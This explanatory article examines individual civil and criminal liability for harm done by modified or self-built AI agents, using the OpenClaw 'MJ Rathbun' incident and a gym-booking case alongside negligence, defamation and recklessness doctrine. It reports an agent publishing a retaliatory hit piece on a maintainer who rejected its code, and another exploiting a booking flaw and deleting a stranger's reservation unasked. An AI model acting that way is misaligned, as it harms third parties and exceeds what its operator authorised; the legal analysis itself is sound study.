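# Individual criminal and civil liability for harms caused by modified or self-built AI agents

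## Modified and self-built agents and the people who may answer for them

The law on liability for modified or self-built AI agents determines when a private person owes compensation, or faces punishment, for harm done by AI software they altered or assembled themselves. An agent is an AI model connected to tools and accounts so that it can take many actions without approval for each one. The operator is the individual who starts the agent and whose instructions it acts on. Much of the dispute is over how far liability should extend beyond the operator to the people who wrote the underlying model and software. The United States, England and the European Union mostly apply general rules on carelessness, crime and defective products, and courts have so far decided very few cases against individual operators.

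An incident in February 2026 raises most of the difficulties. It involved an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into an agent on the user's own computer. According to NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected*, on 10 February the agent, which had the persona "MJ Rathbun", submitted a change to the Python plotting library matplotlib on the code-hosting site GitHub, with benchmarks suggesting a speed gain of about 36%. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission. The project had reserved the task for human newcomers. It also requires a human in the loop who can demonstrate understanding of any new code, according to Shambaugh's description of the policy, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026).

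The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published about Scott Shambaugh. Willison (2026) reproduced the reply, and the link in it includes the date 11 February and the title "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had gone through Shambaugh's earlier contributions and used them to portray him as a hypocrite. Its main complaint, quoted in Mossdorf's *WTF*, was that the project had welcomed Shambaugh's own 25% speed-up but refused the agent's 36% speed-up. A day later, an apology appeared on the same blog, but the first post stayed online.

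GitHub's public records show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came 8 hours in. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh takes this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent. The maintainers later judged the speed-up too fragile to be worth merging, regardless of who had written it.

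Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The operator's account, which Shambaugh reprints but regards as unverifiable, describes little supervision. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog often about its work, and schedule its own reminders for almost everything. Day to day, the operator sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack and admitted not reading it before it went out. When told of the hostile reaction, the operator replied "you should act more professional" and left the agent running. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's eventual apology, which was conditional: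 "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

The operator took precautions to protect themselves, but no comparable safeguards protected the people the agent wrote about. The agent worked inside an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. It also switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it did.

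OpenClaw agents get their character from a plain-text file named SOUL.md, which they read at the start of every session, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. MJ Rathbun's copy described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, push back when necessary, champion free speech and "don't stand down". Its only two limits were that the agent should not be an asshole and should not leak private material, followed by "Everything else is fair game." Shambaugh found the file remarkable mainly for how ordinary it was, with no sign of a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's refusals. In a lawsuit, an operator could point out that no line of the file mentions attacking anyone. A claimant could reply that telling an agent never to back down, giving it a blog and then not reading the blog was likely to lead to a public quarrel.

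It is unclear who wrote the file. OpenClaw's standard template includes text inviting the agent to revise it, and the operator could not say when the lines about free speech and not standing down were added.

### Instructions, tools and weights

People alter agents in three quite different ways, and the MJ Rathbun operator, by the account above, used only the two easiest.

Rewriting the instructions takes no technical skill. The operator edits a text file, and the model stays as its developer released it. The edit is reversible. The edit also leaves readable evidence if the file survives and the agent has not overwritten it.

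Adding tools and permissions changes what the agent can reach. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* divides OpenClaw into a set of prompts, a connector that ties the model to services such as email and messaging, and a timer that lets the agent act on its own schedule. The connector limits how much harm the agent can do, since a model with no email account cannot send an email. *Agents Unleashed* lists spending the user's money among the available permissions. The timer removes a point at which a person would otherwise have checked on the agent. Much of this comes ready-made. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) counted at least 5,705 community-built plugins in OpenClaw's public registry, so an operator may well be running code written by strangers.

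Retraining a model on chosen examples alters the model itself by changing its weights, the numerical parameters it acquired in training. A person who wants to do this outside the developer's control needs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Developers train most released models to refuse certain requests, and a modest amount of retraining can weaken those refusals. Unlike edits to a text file, changes to the weights cannot be understood by reading them, so the person who retrained the model learns the effects only by testing, if they test at all.

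The distinction matters for blame because each change affects a different safeguard. Someone who edits instructions or adds a payment card still relies on the developer's refusal training, but someone who retrains the model to refuse less has deliberately removed part of that protection and will find it harder to argue later that they trusted it.

### From model developer to victim

Many people may be involved when an AI agent harms someone. The model developer trains the model. A modifier, meaning a person who changes a model or agent made by someone else, may retrain it and pass the new version on. Other programmers write the agent software and its plugins. A hosting company may supply the computer on which the model runs. The operator starts the agent, and platforms such as GitHub carry its output. The agent may enter a system that belongs to someone else or damage another person's reputation.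 Lawyers usually use the term "upstream developer" for whoever made the model or agent software that the modifier or operator started from. One person can have several of these roles. For example, a hobbyist who retrains a model, connects it to a browser and leaves it running is modifier, builder and operator at once.

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives an example of how responsibility spreads among the people involved. A user asks the agent to organise project materials and send an update, and a confidential document goes to the wrong group. The cause could be the vague request, the model's planning, the plugin that fetched the files, or the settings that allowed sending without a check. Open models make responsibility even harder to divide, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts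 of AI Systems?*, says this is because thousands of developers may copy and modify such a model, with no single organisation maintaining every version.

In August 2026, a technology professional in Australia asked an OpenClaw agent, running on Anthropic's Claude model, to book a gym class. According to AUSCERT (2026), the agent found a flaw in the gym's booking system, reserved places weeks earlier than the gym allowed, and removed another member's booking, which it could not restore. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* collected differing views on who was responsible. The security researcher Florian Roth emphasized the role of the user, who had asked whether the agent could move him to first place when no legitimate feature did that. Others blamed the gym's software. But according to one report, the agent made the first cancellation before the user had asked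 for anything like that.

The MJ Rathbun incident has the same structure, but the human is less visible. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) uses it as a test case for tort law, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. The operator had authorised an open-ended aim and a channel for publishing, but no human reviewed the specific claims that were published. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) assessed OpenClaw using a 20-question checklist for accountability failures and found 17 of the 20 conditions present. In its reading of the incident, the only identifiable actor was the agent, which nobody can sue or imprison. Private rules have a similar gap. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compares the policies of six open-source projects. Only matplotlib and LLVM, a project that builds compiler tools, dealt explicitly with autonomous agents. The other four put responsibility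 on "the contributor" and did not provide for a submission with no human contributor.

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in their place would have expected harm of this kind. The statute therefore leaves developers, modifiers and users all open to liability, but it doesn't determine which of them pays, and it helps a victim only if the victim can find the operator.

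### Civil and criminal liability, and degrees of fault

The same conduct can lead to both civil and criminal liability. Civil liability exists mainly to compensate the injured person, who can sue for damages or a court order to stop the conduct. In the United States and England, the claimant normally must show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Some European systems require more, and German judges must be fully convinced even in a civil case. Criminal liability exists to punish and deter on the public's behalf. The state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can bring a fine, a prison sentence and a criminal record. A criminal fine goes to the state, so a victim who wants money usually needs a civil claim or a separate compensation order.

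Shambaugh's estimates of what happened to him show how much the standard of proof matters. He puts 75% on the agent having written the attack without instruction or review, 20% on the operator having directed or approved it, and 5% on a human posing as an AI. On these estimates, a claim of deliberate attack would fail even under the lower civil standard, because the two deliberate scenarios total only 25%. A claim of careless supervision would be stronger, because in the most likely scenario the operator configured the agent, released it and barely monitored it. These are the victim's estimates, based on public traces and an anonymous account, and a court with the agent's full logs might reach very different ones.

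The amount of fault that a claimant or prosecutor must prove also varies. From least to most blameworthy, the usual steps are:

- Strict liability: the person is liable for the harm without proof of fault, however careful they were.
- Negligence: the person failed to take the care a reasonable person would take against a foreseeable risk to others.
- Recklessness: the person knew of a serious and unjustified risk and took it anyway.
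- Knowledge: the person was practically certain that the harm would follow, whether or not they wanted it.
- Intent: the person acted in order to bring the harm about.

Most civil claims for accidental harm rest on negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the state's general rule as making everyone responsible for their wilful acts and for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". According to Axios, a core dispute is whether AI agents should fall under strict liability instead. Serious crimes usually require at least recklessness. In the United Kingdom, however, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that negligence can show "such disregard for the life and safety of others" that it amounts to a crime.

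Only a human being can be at fault in this sense, so the apology on MJ Rathbun's blog is not an admission by the operator, who may not have known about it when it appeared. A person's legal position can also change while the agent is running. Before 11 February, the operator could say they had never considered that the agent might attack a maintainer. Once the agent had reported the reaction to its post, the operator could no longer say this. If a second attack had followed during the remaining days of operation, a claimant would have had a much stronger case for recklessness.

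### The hobbyist case

A single hypothetical makes it easier to compare how different rules would work. All its figures are invented.

A hobbyist downloads an open-weight model, retrains it to refuse fewer requests, gives it access to email, a browser and a means of payment, and leaves it running. The agent breaks into a small firm's computer system and causes $200,000 of damage. When the hobbyist switched it on, the chance of such harm was 5%. Precautions costing $2,000 would have cut that chance to 1%. They might have included a spending cap, testing on an isolated network and a rule that the agent must ask before it logs in anywhere new. The hobbyist has $20,000 in assets.

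The 5% figure is an assumption, because measured rates of agent misbehaviour vary too much between models and tasks to give a single number. The break-in is more realistic, since the gym agent exploited a booking system without any retraining.

On these facts the hobbyist did not intend the break-in, and a 5% chance is far below the practical certainty that knowledge requires. The example deliberately leaves out the facts that would settle whether the hobbyist was negligent or reckless. A hobbyist who never thought about other people's systems is at most negligent, but one who left the agent on overnight after watching it probe a stranger's server during a test run looks reckless. Either way, even if the firm won in full, it could collect at most a tenth of its loss from the hobbyist. It would have good reason to seek the rest from someone with more money, starting with the developer whose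 refusal training the hobbyist had weakened.

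## The view that negligence law already covers the operator

The small firm in the hobbyist case can already sue the hobbyist for negligence, and defenders of existing law think this is enough. A court would look at the hobbyist's decisions to weaken a model's refusals, give it a browser and a means of payment, and leave it unattended. Judges have long dealt with people who started something risky and then left it alone. They would not need to decide what the agent understood or whether software can be at fault.

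Relying on negligence also has practical advantages. It already applies, and it needs no statutory definition of AI that could soon become outdated. The care it requires increases with the risk, so someone whose agent can log in to other people's systems must take many more precautions to protect strangers than someone whose agent sorts their own photographs. Operators who take reasonable care owe no damages, so careful hobbyists can keep experimenting.

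Herbosch (2025) defends this view at length in *Liability for AI Agents*. Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, thinks that many scholars exaggerate how disruptive AI is for the law, a habit called technological exceptionalism in the article. People who rely on an agent know that it will sometimes make mistakes, so they are taking a risk, and courts have always had to judge whether risks were reasonable. Medical negligence law, for example, holds doctors liable for taking unacceptable risks, not for every patient they fail to save.

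Herbosch does want some reform. Herbosch's shorter essay, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), proposes strict liability for developers whose poor training data makes an agent perform badly, but relies on ordinary negligence for users who understand the agent's risks.

### The five elements

A claimant in an American state court must prove duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and injury (Abungu, 2026, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*). English claimants must prove much the same things.

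The firm must first show that the hobbyist owed it a duty of care. Such a duty can exist between strangers, as it does between drivers and the people they hit. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, recognises a general duty of reasonable care towards anyone whom one's conduct puts at risk of physical harm. California's Civil Code has a similar rule, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee summarises as a duty, without any contract, not to injure another's person or property. Duty should therefore be easy to establish if the agent damaged the firm's property, but much harder if the firm only lost money.

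Breach means falling short of reasonable care. Herbosch gives people who deploy agents two main tasks, choosing an agent suited to the job and supervising it diligently. Developers have further tasks, including testing the system and keeping accurate logs of its performance. A hobbyist who retrains a model probably takes on some of both sets of tasks, because the original developer never tested the retrained version.

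American courts and scholars often use the Hand formula to decide how much care negligence law requires. Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a dispute over a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Under the formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. If a precaution reduces the risk without removing it, its burden should be compared with the expected harm it prevents.

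In the hobbyist case, the precautions lower the chance of a $200,000 harm from 5% to 1%, which cuts the expected harm from $10,000 to $2,000. They cost $2,000, which is less than the $8,000 reduction, so leaving them out is a breach.

This result would hold even if the figures were fairly far off. Precautions that remove four-fifths of the risk are worth their cost whenever the initial risk is above 1.25%. At an initial risk of 5%, they are worth it whenever the break-in would cost more than $50,000. The precautions would also partly prevent other harms that the agent might have done with the same permissions, such as spending money without authority, and the calculation leaves all of these out.

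Courts seldom have numbers like these and would probably assess each precaution separately. A spending cap would not have stopped the break-in. A rule that the agent must ask before logging in anywhere new might well have stopped it, and it requires little except the hobbyist's attention. But Herbosch points out that people who keep having to dismiss warnings become less vigilant about the ones that matter, so a court could reasonably expect the hobbyist to approve new logins but not every click.

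An operator might reply that nobody could have supervised the agent properly, because it worked too fast or through the night. Herbosch answers that attention then moves to the decisions to use the agent at all and to keep using it. So even when supervision is designed out of the system, a court can still assess a human choice made at an earlier point.

Factual cause usually depends on whether the loss would have happened if the defendant had taken care. On the case's figures, the precautions would have prevented four in five such break-ins. Unless the logs contain evidence to the contrary, the firm can therefore show that the hobbyist's carelessness more likely than not caused its loss.

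Slightly different figures would defeat the claim. Suppose the precautions cut the risk only from 5% to 3%. They would still prevent $4,000 of expected harm at a cost of $2,000, so leaving them out would still be a breach. But the chance that they would have prevented this particular break-in would be only 40%, so the firm would lose. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" approach from medical malpractice, where a court multiplies the total harm by the probability that the negligence caused it. The firm would then recover $80,000. Extending that approach from patients to hacked businesses would change the law, even if judges made the change rather than legislators.

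Proximate cause limits how far liability extends along a chain of consequences. Abungu quotes a 1983 Connecticut case in which the test was whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A claim can fail if the type of injury was unforeseeable, if the chain of events was too strange, or if the victim was outside the group that the defendant put at risk. But courts can accept quite strange chains of events. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, a collision derailed a railway engine, which ran round a circular track and hit the same train again, injuring a passenger. The court held that the injury was foreseeable.

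The hobbyist would have trouble contesting this element, because unauthorised entry is exactly the risk that a login rule guards against. The hobbyist also couldn't easily argue that the agent's decision was another person's intervening act, since an agent isn't a legal person. A customer of the firm would have a weaker claim. If the break-in delayed a delivery and the customer's factory stood idle for a week, a court might well find that loss too remote.

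Finally, the firm must prove its damage. If it was partly at fault, the court may reduce its award. For example, if the court found the firm a quarter at fault for ignoring a known security flaw, a $200,000 award would fall to $150,000.

### How precisely the operator must foresee the harm

Foreseeability matters to duty, breach and proximate cause, which are three of the five stages. The outcome often depends on how general a description of the harm the court accepts. The firm's lawyer would say that an agent with a browser, weakened refusals and no supervision may enter systems without permission, which almost anyone who thought about it would expect. The hobbyist's lawyer would describe the exact chain of steps, which nobody would have predicted: the agent misread an instruction, found an old password in a public file, tried it on a supplier's website and reached the firm's server from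 there.

American law clearly favours the more general description when deciding breach. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and both drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They owe very different damages but were equally negligent, because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. The House of Lords decided a comparable case in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). A boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole, and an unexpected explosion burned him badly. The court allowed the claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps beside an open manhole.

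Herbosch applies this directly to AI. The operator needs to foresee only the category of harm, so the unpredictability of an agent's individual decisions is no defence. This is a good answer to the common objection that operators cannot know what their agents will do next. A dog owner can likewise be negligent without knowing whom the dog will bite.

A description of the harm can also be too general. "Software sometimes causes harm" is true of every program, so if foreseeing that were enough, foreseeability would exclude nothing. Nor can anyone choose a precaution against "harm" in general. A sensible middle level is the one at which a person would choose precautions. The hobbyist can see the point of a login rule without knowing which password the agent will find, because the rule works against nearly all such chains of events.

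Herbosch's argument is limited, however, by its assumption of "weak" AI, which performs specific tasks and so produces readily identifiable harms, such as a wrong diagnosis or a car crash. Herbosch accepts that greater autonomy could eventually make even the category of harm unpredictable. An agent with a browser, an email account and a payment card is already much less limited than a diagnostic tool. The argument still works where the harm follows fairly directly from a permission, as when an agent with a payment card makes bad purchases or one with a blog publishes damaging posts. It is weaker where an agent combines harmless permissions in a way that surprises even specialists. How much an ordinary operator should know about such behaviour is partly an empirical question.

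Hindsight can also hurt operators, because a break-in seems more predictable after it has happened. American courts are supposed to judge defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time, so an operator's early test runs and error messages may matter more than anything experts say later.

### Abungu's "abstraction choices"

Abungu, a doctoral candidate at Cambridge, also thinks that negligence law can handle these cases, but with an adjustment. Several scholars have concluded that negligence claims will often fail because a developer may truthfully tell a court that nobody could have predicted what its system did. Abungu replies that developers chose to build unpredictable systems and should not benefit from that unpredictability in court.

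The argument relies on abstraction, which in computer science means specifying a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. In an example Abungu takes from the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and co-authors, the designer of a coffee machine deals with water and beans but doesn't ask where they came from. AI developers make similar choices. They set a mathematical goal, let training find whatever rules achieve it best, and accept that people can't read the result. They could use simpler models, such as decision trees, which are easier to inspect but less capable. They also choose to make systems autonomous, for instance by rewarding good outcomes and leaving the system to work out the steps.

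One might object that no decision tree could do what a modern agent does, so the real alternative is to build no agent. Abungu partly accepts this, writing that the risks of abstraction are inseparable from its benefits. I therefore think the argument is best read as one about who should bear a known uncertainty. It doesn't show that developers overlooked a safer design.

Abungu's proposal has three parts:

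- Courts should keep the existing rules on foreseeability where these already help injured people.
- Where judges demand detailed proof of foreseeability before they recognise a duty, they should use broad categories. A developer would owe a duty in respect of any personal injury that resulted from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of its autonomous agent. (Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.)
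- Juries should go on examining the facts closely when they decide breach and proximate cause, so that a duty does not automatically lead to liability.

The second part would matter more in some states than in others. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty question. Oregon's courts in effect presume it. Judges in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless strong policy reasons displace it, and Abungu would limit those reasons to extraordinary ones such as national security. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case, which gives judges more opportunity to dismiss a claim before a jury hears it.

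Abungu illustrates the difference with a hospital whose scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. Under the fact-specific approach, the developer could argue that nobody would have anticipated this particular scheduling error, and might win without a trial. Under Abungu's approach, the family could establish the duty just by showing a personal injury of a listed kind. The developer could still tell the jury that it had tested the agent properly.

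This argument concerns developers and personal injury, and only part of it applies to the hobbyist. The half about opacity mostly fails, because every capable open-weight model is hard to interpret and the hobbyist had no transparent alternative. The half about autonomy applies well, since the hobbyist chose to let the agent act without approval and could have changed the settings to prevent this. The retraining is an even clearer case, because the hobbyist deliberately replaced behaviour the developer had tested with untested behaviour.

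The argument is weaker against someone who installs an agent and accepts its default settings. If the software came with a timer that lets the agent act on its own schedule, the operator chose autonomy in a sense, but the programmer who set the default made much of that choice.

Abungu's reasons also fit individuals less well. One is that companies are good at understanding legal rules and adapting to them, which may not be true of a person experimenting at home. Another is the special importance that tort law gives to people's bodies and minds. The proposal excludes purely financial loss, so it would not help the firm in the hobbyist case recover its lost revenue. It would help if the agent had injured a patient by disrupting a clinic's computers, although judges would first have to extend the proposal from developers to modifiers. Abungu mentions modification only briefly, saying that a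 jury might find that extensive enough changes absolve the developer.

### The 2026 English legal statement

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of English judges, barristers and academics, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It explains in detail how the group expects existing law to apply to harm that nobody caused deliberately. It doesn't bind any court. But according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, courts and practitioners have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, so judges will probably take this one seriously.

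Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reproduces the taskforce's most relevant passage. The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The words "of the kind" describe the acts at the general level that favours the firm. The taskforce adds that much will depend on the AI's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy, and the supervision that someone exercised "or should have" exercised.

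A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that people who develop, deploy or operate AI will generally not be liable to strangers unless they were negligent or acted deliberately. This part of the statement qualifies the passage above, which on its own could suggest that a deployer is liable for any foreseeable harm, however careful they were. The hobbyist's missing precautions would therefore still matter. A&O Shearman also reports the taskforce's view that failing to oversee an AI system's outputs is likely to be negligent, but that remark is about professionals. A court might expect less of an amateur handling a harmless task, though I doubt it would excuse one who had deliberately removed a safeguard.

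The statement also makes it more likely that liability will rest with the operator. The taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty covering unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Liability is then more likely to fall on those who build applications on the model or deploy them, and the hobbyist did both.

The taskforce recognises that claimants may struggle to prove why an AI system acted as it did. It suggests that a court could draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records added to the uncertainty, which could help the firm a lot if the hobbyist had turned off logging. The taskforce also suggests simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails. These should be unusually practical with an open-weight model, since an expert can run the original and retrained versions on the same task many times and count the break-ins.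 The results might favour the hobbyist, because if the original model broke in just as often, the retraining would not have caused the loss. This is possible, since the agent that interfered with the gym's bookings in Australia needed no retraining to do so.

English courts have occasionally relaxed the test where such evidence is impossible to obtain. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), it was scientifically impossible to establish which exposure had caused an illness, and the House of Lords accepted proof that the defendant had materially increased the risk. Courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, so the firm may be unable to rely on it in the version of the case with a 40% chance of causation. The taskforce reports only that some people argue for extending it.

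The taskforce concedes that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable without developing the existing rules. This difficulty applies less to an operator who chose the level of autonomy than to a company several steps away, but the concession still weakens the claim that English law is already sufficient.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has passed a statute that defenders of existing law can mostly accept. Assembly Bill 316 added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026. Subsection (b), as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), provides that "it shall not be a defense, and the defendant may not assert ...".

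The section covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI, and the hobbyist did at least two of the three. The section does not limit the rule to businesses.

Subsection (c) preserves arguments about causation and foreseeability, "any other affirmative defense", and evidence about the "comparative fault of any other person or entity". The hobbyist could therefore argue that the break-in would have happened even with precautions, that no reasonable person would have expected it, or that the firm or the upstream developer was partly to blame.

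Subsection (c) was not in the original bill. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed an earlier version in June 2025, the business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final wording addresses that concern but also leaves the ban fairly narrow. The hobbyist may not deny liability on the ground that the agent caused the harm, but may still use the agent's logs to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The firm must still prove every element of its claim.

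The section probably changed the law little. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with an autonomy defence. It cited a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. In a letter to the governor, the University of San Diego (2025) supported the bill on the grounds that it only clarified what even its opponents thought the law should be. The section may still save claimants some time, since they no longer have to argue the point in every case.

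### Financial loss and reputation

The most serious difficulty for the view that negligence is enough is that American law has no general duty to take care to avoid causing other people purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant's person or property. Herbosch notes this limit but deals mainly with situations where a duty already exists. English law is similar. Pinsent Masons reported that the taskforce's draft of January 2026 required a "special relationship" between the parties before a claimant could recover for economic harm. One reason for such rules is that a single mistake can cost a very large number of people money, and courts are reluctant to make one defendant pay them all.

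The hobbyist case involves $200,000 of "damage" of an unspecified kind. If the agent physically ruined the firm's equipment, the firm has an ordinary property claim and can normally recover the income it lost as a result. If the agent only copied files, and the firm spent the money on investigators, staff overtime and refunds to customers, a court may find that the hobbyist owed no duty. Courts may disagree on whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

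Without a duty of care, the Hand formula does not help the firm. The hobbyist would owe nothing in negligence, even though a $2,000 precaution would have prevented $8,000 of expected harm. The firm might sue under a computer-misuse statute, but such statutes usually require intentional or knowing access, and the hobbyist never meant to enter the firm's system. Since agents work mostly through accounts, files and payments, a large share of the harm they do may be purely financial, like the firm's. Judges could develop the duty rules case by case, as they have before, but a claimant today can't count on them doing so.

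Harm to reputation also has its own rules. In the United States, under the Supreme Court's decisions in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private person must generally prove at least negligence, while a public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about its truth.

That distinction could decide a case like Scott Shambaugh's. If a court treated Shambaugh as a private person, it could ask whether a reasonable operator would let an agent publish accusations about named people without reading them first. If it treated him as a public figure in open-source software, an operator who never read the post would have a strong defence, having had no opportunity to doubt it. This gives operators a perverse incentive not to read what their agents publish. Under either standard, much of the post was opinion about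 Shambaugh's motives, and American law rarely allows damages for opinion.

English defamation law is harsher on whoever counts as the publisher, because the claimant does not generally have to prove that the publisher was careless about the truth. The claimant must show serious harm to their reputation, and the dispute is then often about who published the statement. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* reports that the taskforce thinks this depends heavily on the facts. A commercial publisher that uses AI to write for its own website is the most likely to count as a publisher, and a model developer that only licensed its model is the least likely. The final statement also adds an approach that Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* describes as "participation or authorisation". The MJ Rathbun operator, who told the agent to blog often, would find it hard to deny authorising publication in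 general, but could still dispute authorising an attack on a particular person.

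## The view that criminal law can reach reckless deployment

The main practical reason for wanting criminal law to cover people who set dangerous agents running is that prison can deter them regardless of their savings. A civil judgment is a weak deterrent for someone like the hobbyist, who could pay only a tenth of the firm's loss. Supporters can also point out that courts already punish people for consciously taking serious and unjustified risks with other people's lives or property.

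The defendant also does not have to be present when the harm happens. In *Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Barnett Welansky, who ran the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston, where a fire had killed nearly 500 people. Welansky was in hospital that night, but he was guilty because he had run the club with emergency exits locked or blocked. An operator who is asleep when an agent does harm could likewise be guilty because of how they set up the agent.

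This reasoning works well when an agent injures a person or breaks a physical object, but much less well for the break-in in the hobbyist case, because the main computer crime statutes require more than recklessness about the break-in itself.

### Recklessness, negligence and wilful blindness

Many states have drawn on the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute completed in 1962. Under section 2.02(2)(c), a person is reckless if he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. A prosecutor therefore has to prove that the defendant was aware of a substantial, unjustified risk and that ignoring it was much worse than an ordinary lapse.

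A 5% chance of harm can be a substantial risk. In *People v. Hall* (2000), about a skier who had killed another man on the slopes, the Colorado Supreme Court held that a substantial risk need not be more likely than not to cause harm, and that courts must consider the likelihood of the harm together with its size. A 5% chance of killing someone would surely qualify. A 5% chance of costing a firm $200,000 is more debatable. The prosecution would find it easier to show that the risk was unjustifiable, since $2,000 of precautions would have removed most of it. A jury would have to decide whether omitting those precautions was a gross deviation from reasonable care, and the hobbyist's decision to weaken the model's refusals would count heavily.

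English law sets a lower threshold because it doesn't require a substantial risk or a gross deviation from reasonable conduct. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to go out. It spread and caused about £1 million of damage. Under the earlier case of *Caldwell*, a court could convict them because the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable adult. The House of Lords overruled *Caldwell* and quashed the convictions. Since then, a defendant is reckless about a result only if they are aware of a risk that it will occur and taking that risk is unreasonable in the circumstances known to them.

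The hobbyist example did not specify what the hobbyist knew, so here are three versions. The deliberate operator told the agent to get into the firm's system. The warned operator watched the agent probe a stranger's server during a test run, then left it running overnight. The oblivious operator never thought about other people's computers.

The deliberate operator satisfies both tests, because proof of intent also suffices for an offence of recklessness. The warned operator is reckless in England unless there was a good reason to leave the agent on, and is probably reckless under the Model Penal Code too. The test run matters because it made the operator aware of the risk and was also evidence that this particular agent was more dangerous than the 5% figure suggests.

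The warned operator might argue that they merely did nothing, which criminal law seldom punishes. The House of Lords dealt with a similar argument in *R v Miller* (1983). James Miller, who was squatting in a house, fell asleep holding a lit cigarette and woke to find the mattress smouldering. He moved to another room and went back to sleep. The court upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the danger and did nothing to stop it once he knew about it. An operator who leaves an agent running after learning what it is doing seems to be in much the same position, and can switch it off more easily than Miller could have put out the fire.

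The oblivious operator is not reckless under either test, however obvious the danger was to everyone else. The natural charge would be criminal negligence. Section 2.02(2)(d) of the Code still requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk and a gross deviation, but the defendant need only be someone who *should* have been aware of the risk. Negligence is enough for few offences, and most of those involve a death. Under the Code, negligently damaging property is an offence only if the defendant used fire, explosives or other dangerous means. A court might treat an agent with a browser as a "dangerous means", but that would stretch the phrase.

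In England, gross negligence manslaughter could apply if an agent disabled a hospital's equipment and a patient died. But failing to check for danger can help the defendant. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist had failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes, where there were signs of the condition that later killed him. The Court of Appeal quashed her manslaughter conviction because the risk of death had to be foreseeable from what she knew, not from what a proper examination would have revealed. An operator who never opened the agent's logs would rely on this case.

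The doctrine of wilful blindness closes part of that loophole. The US Supreme Court set out its two requirements in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Someone who turns off logging because they suspect what they would find in the logs may qualify. The oblivious operator does not, because they suspected nothing, and the warned operator qualifies only if they thought the fact highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Even when both requirements are met, wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge but not for intent.

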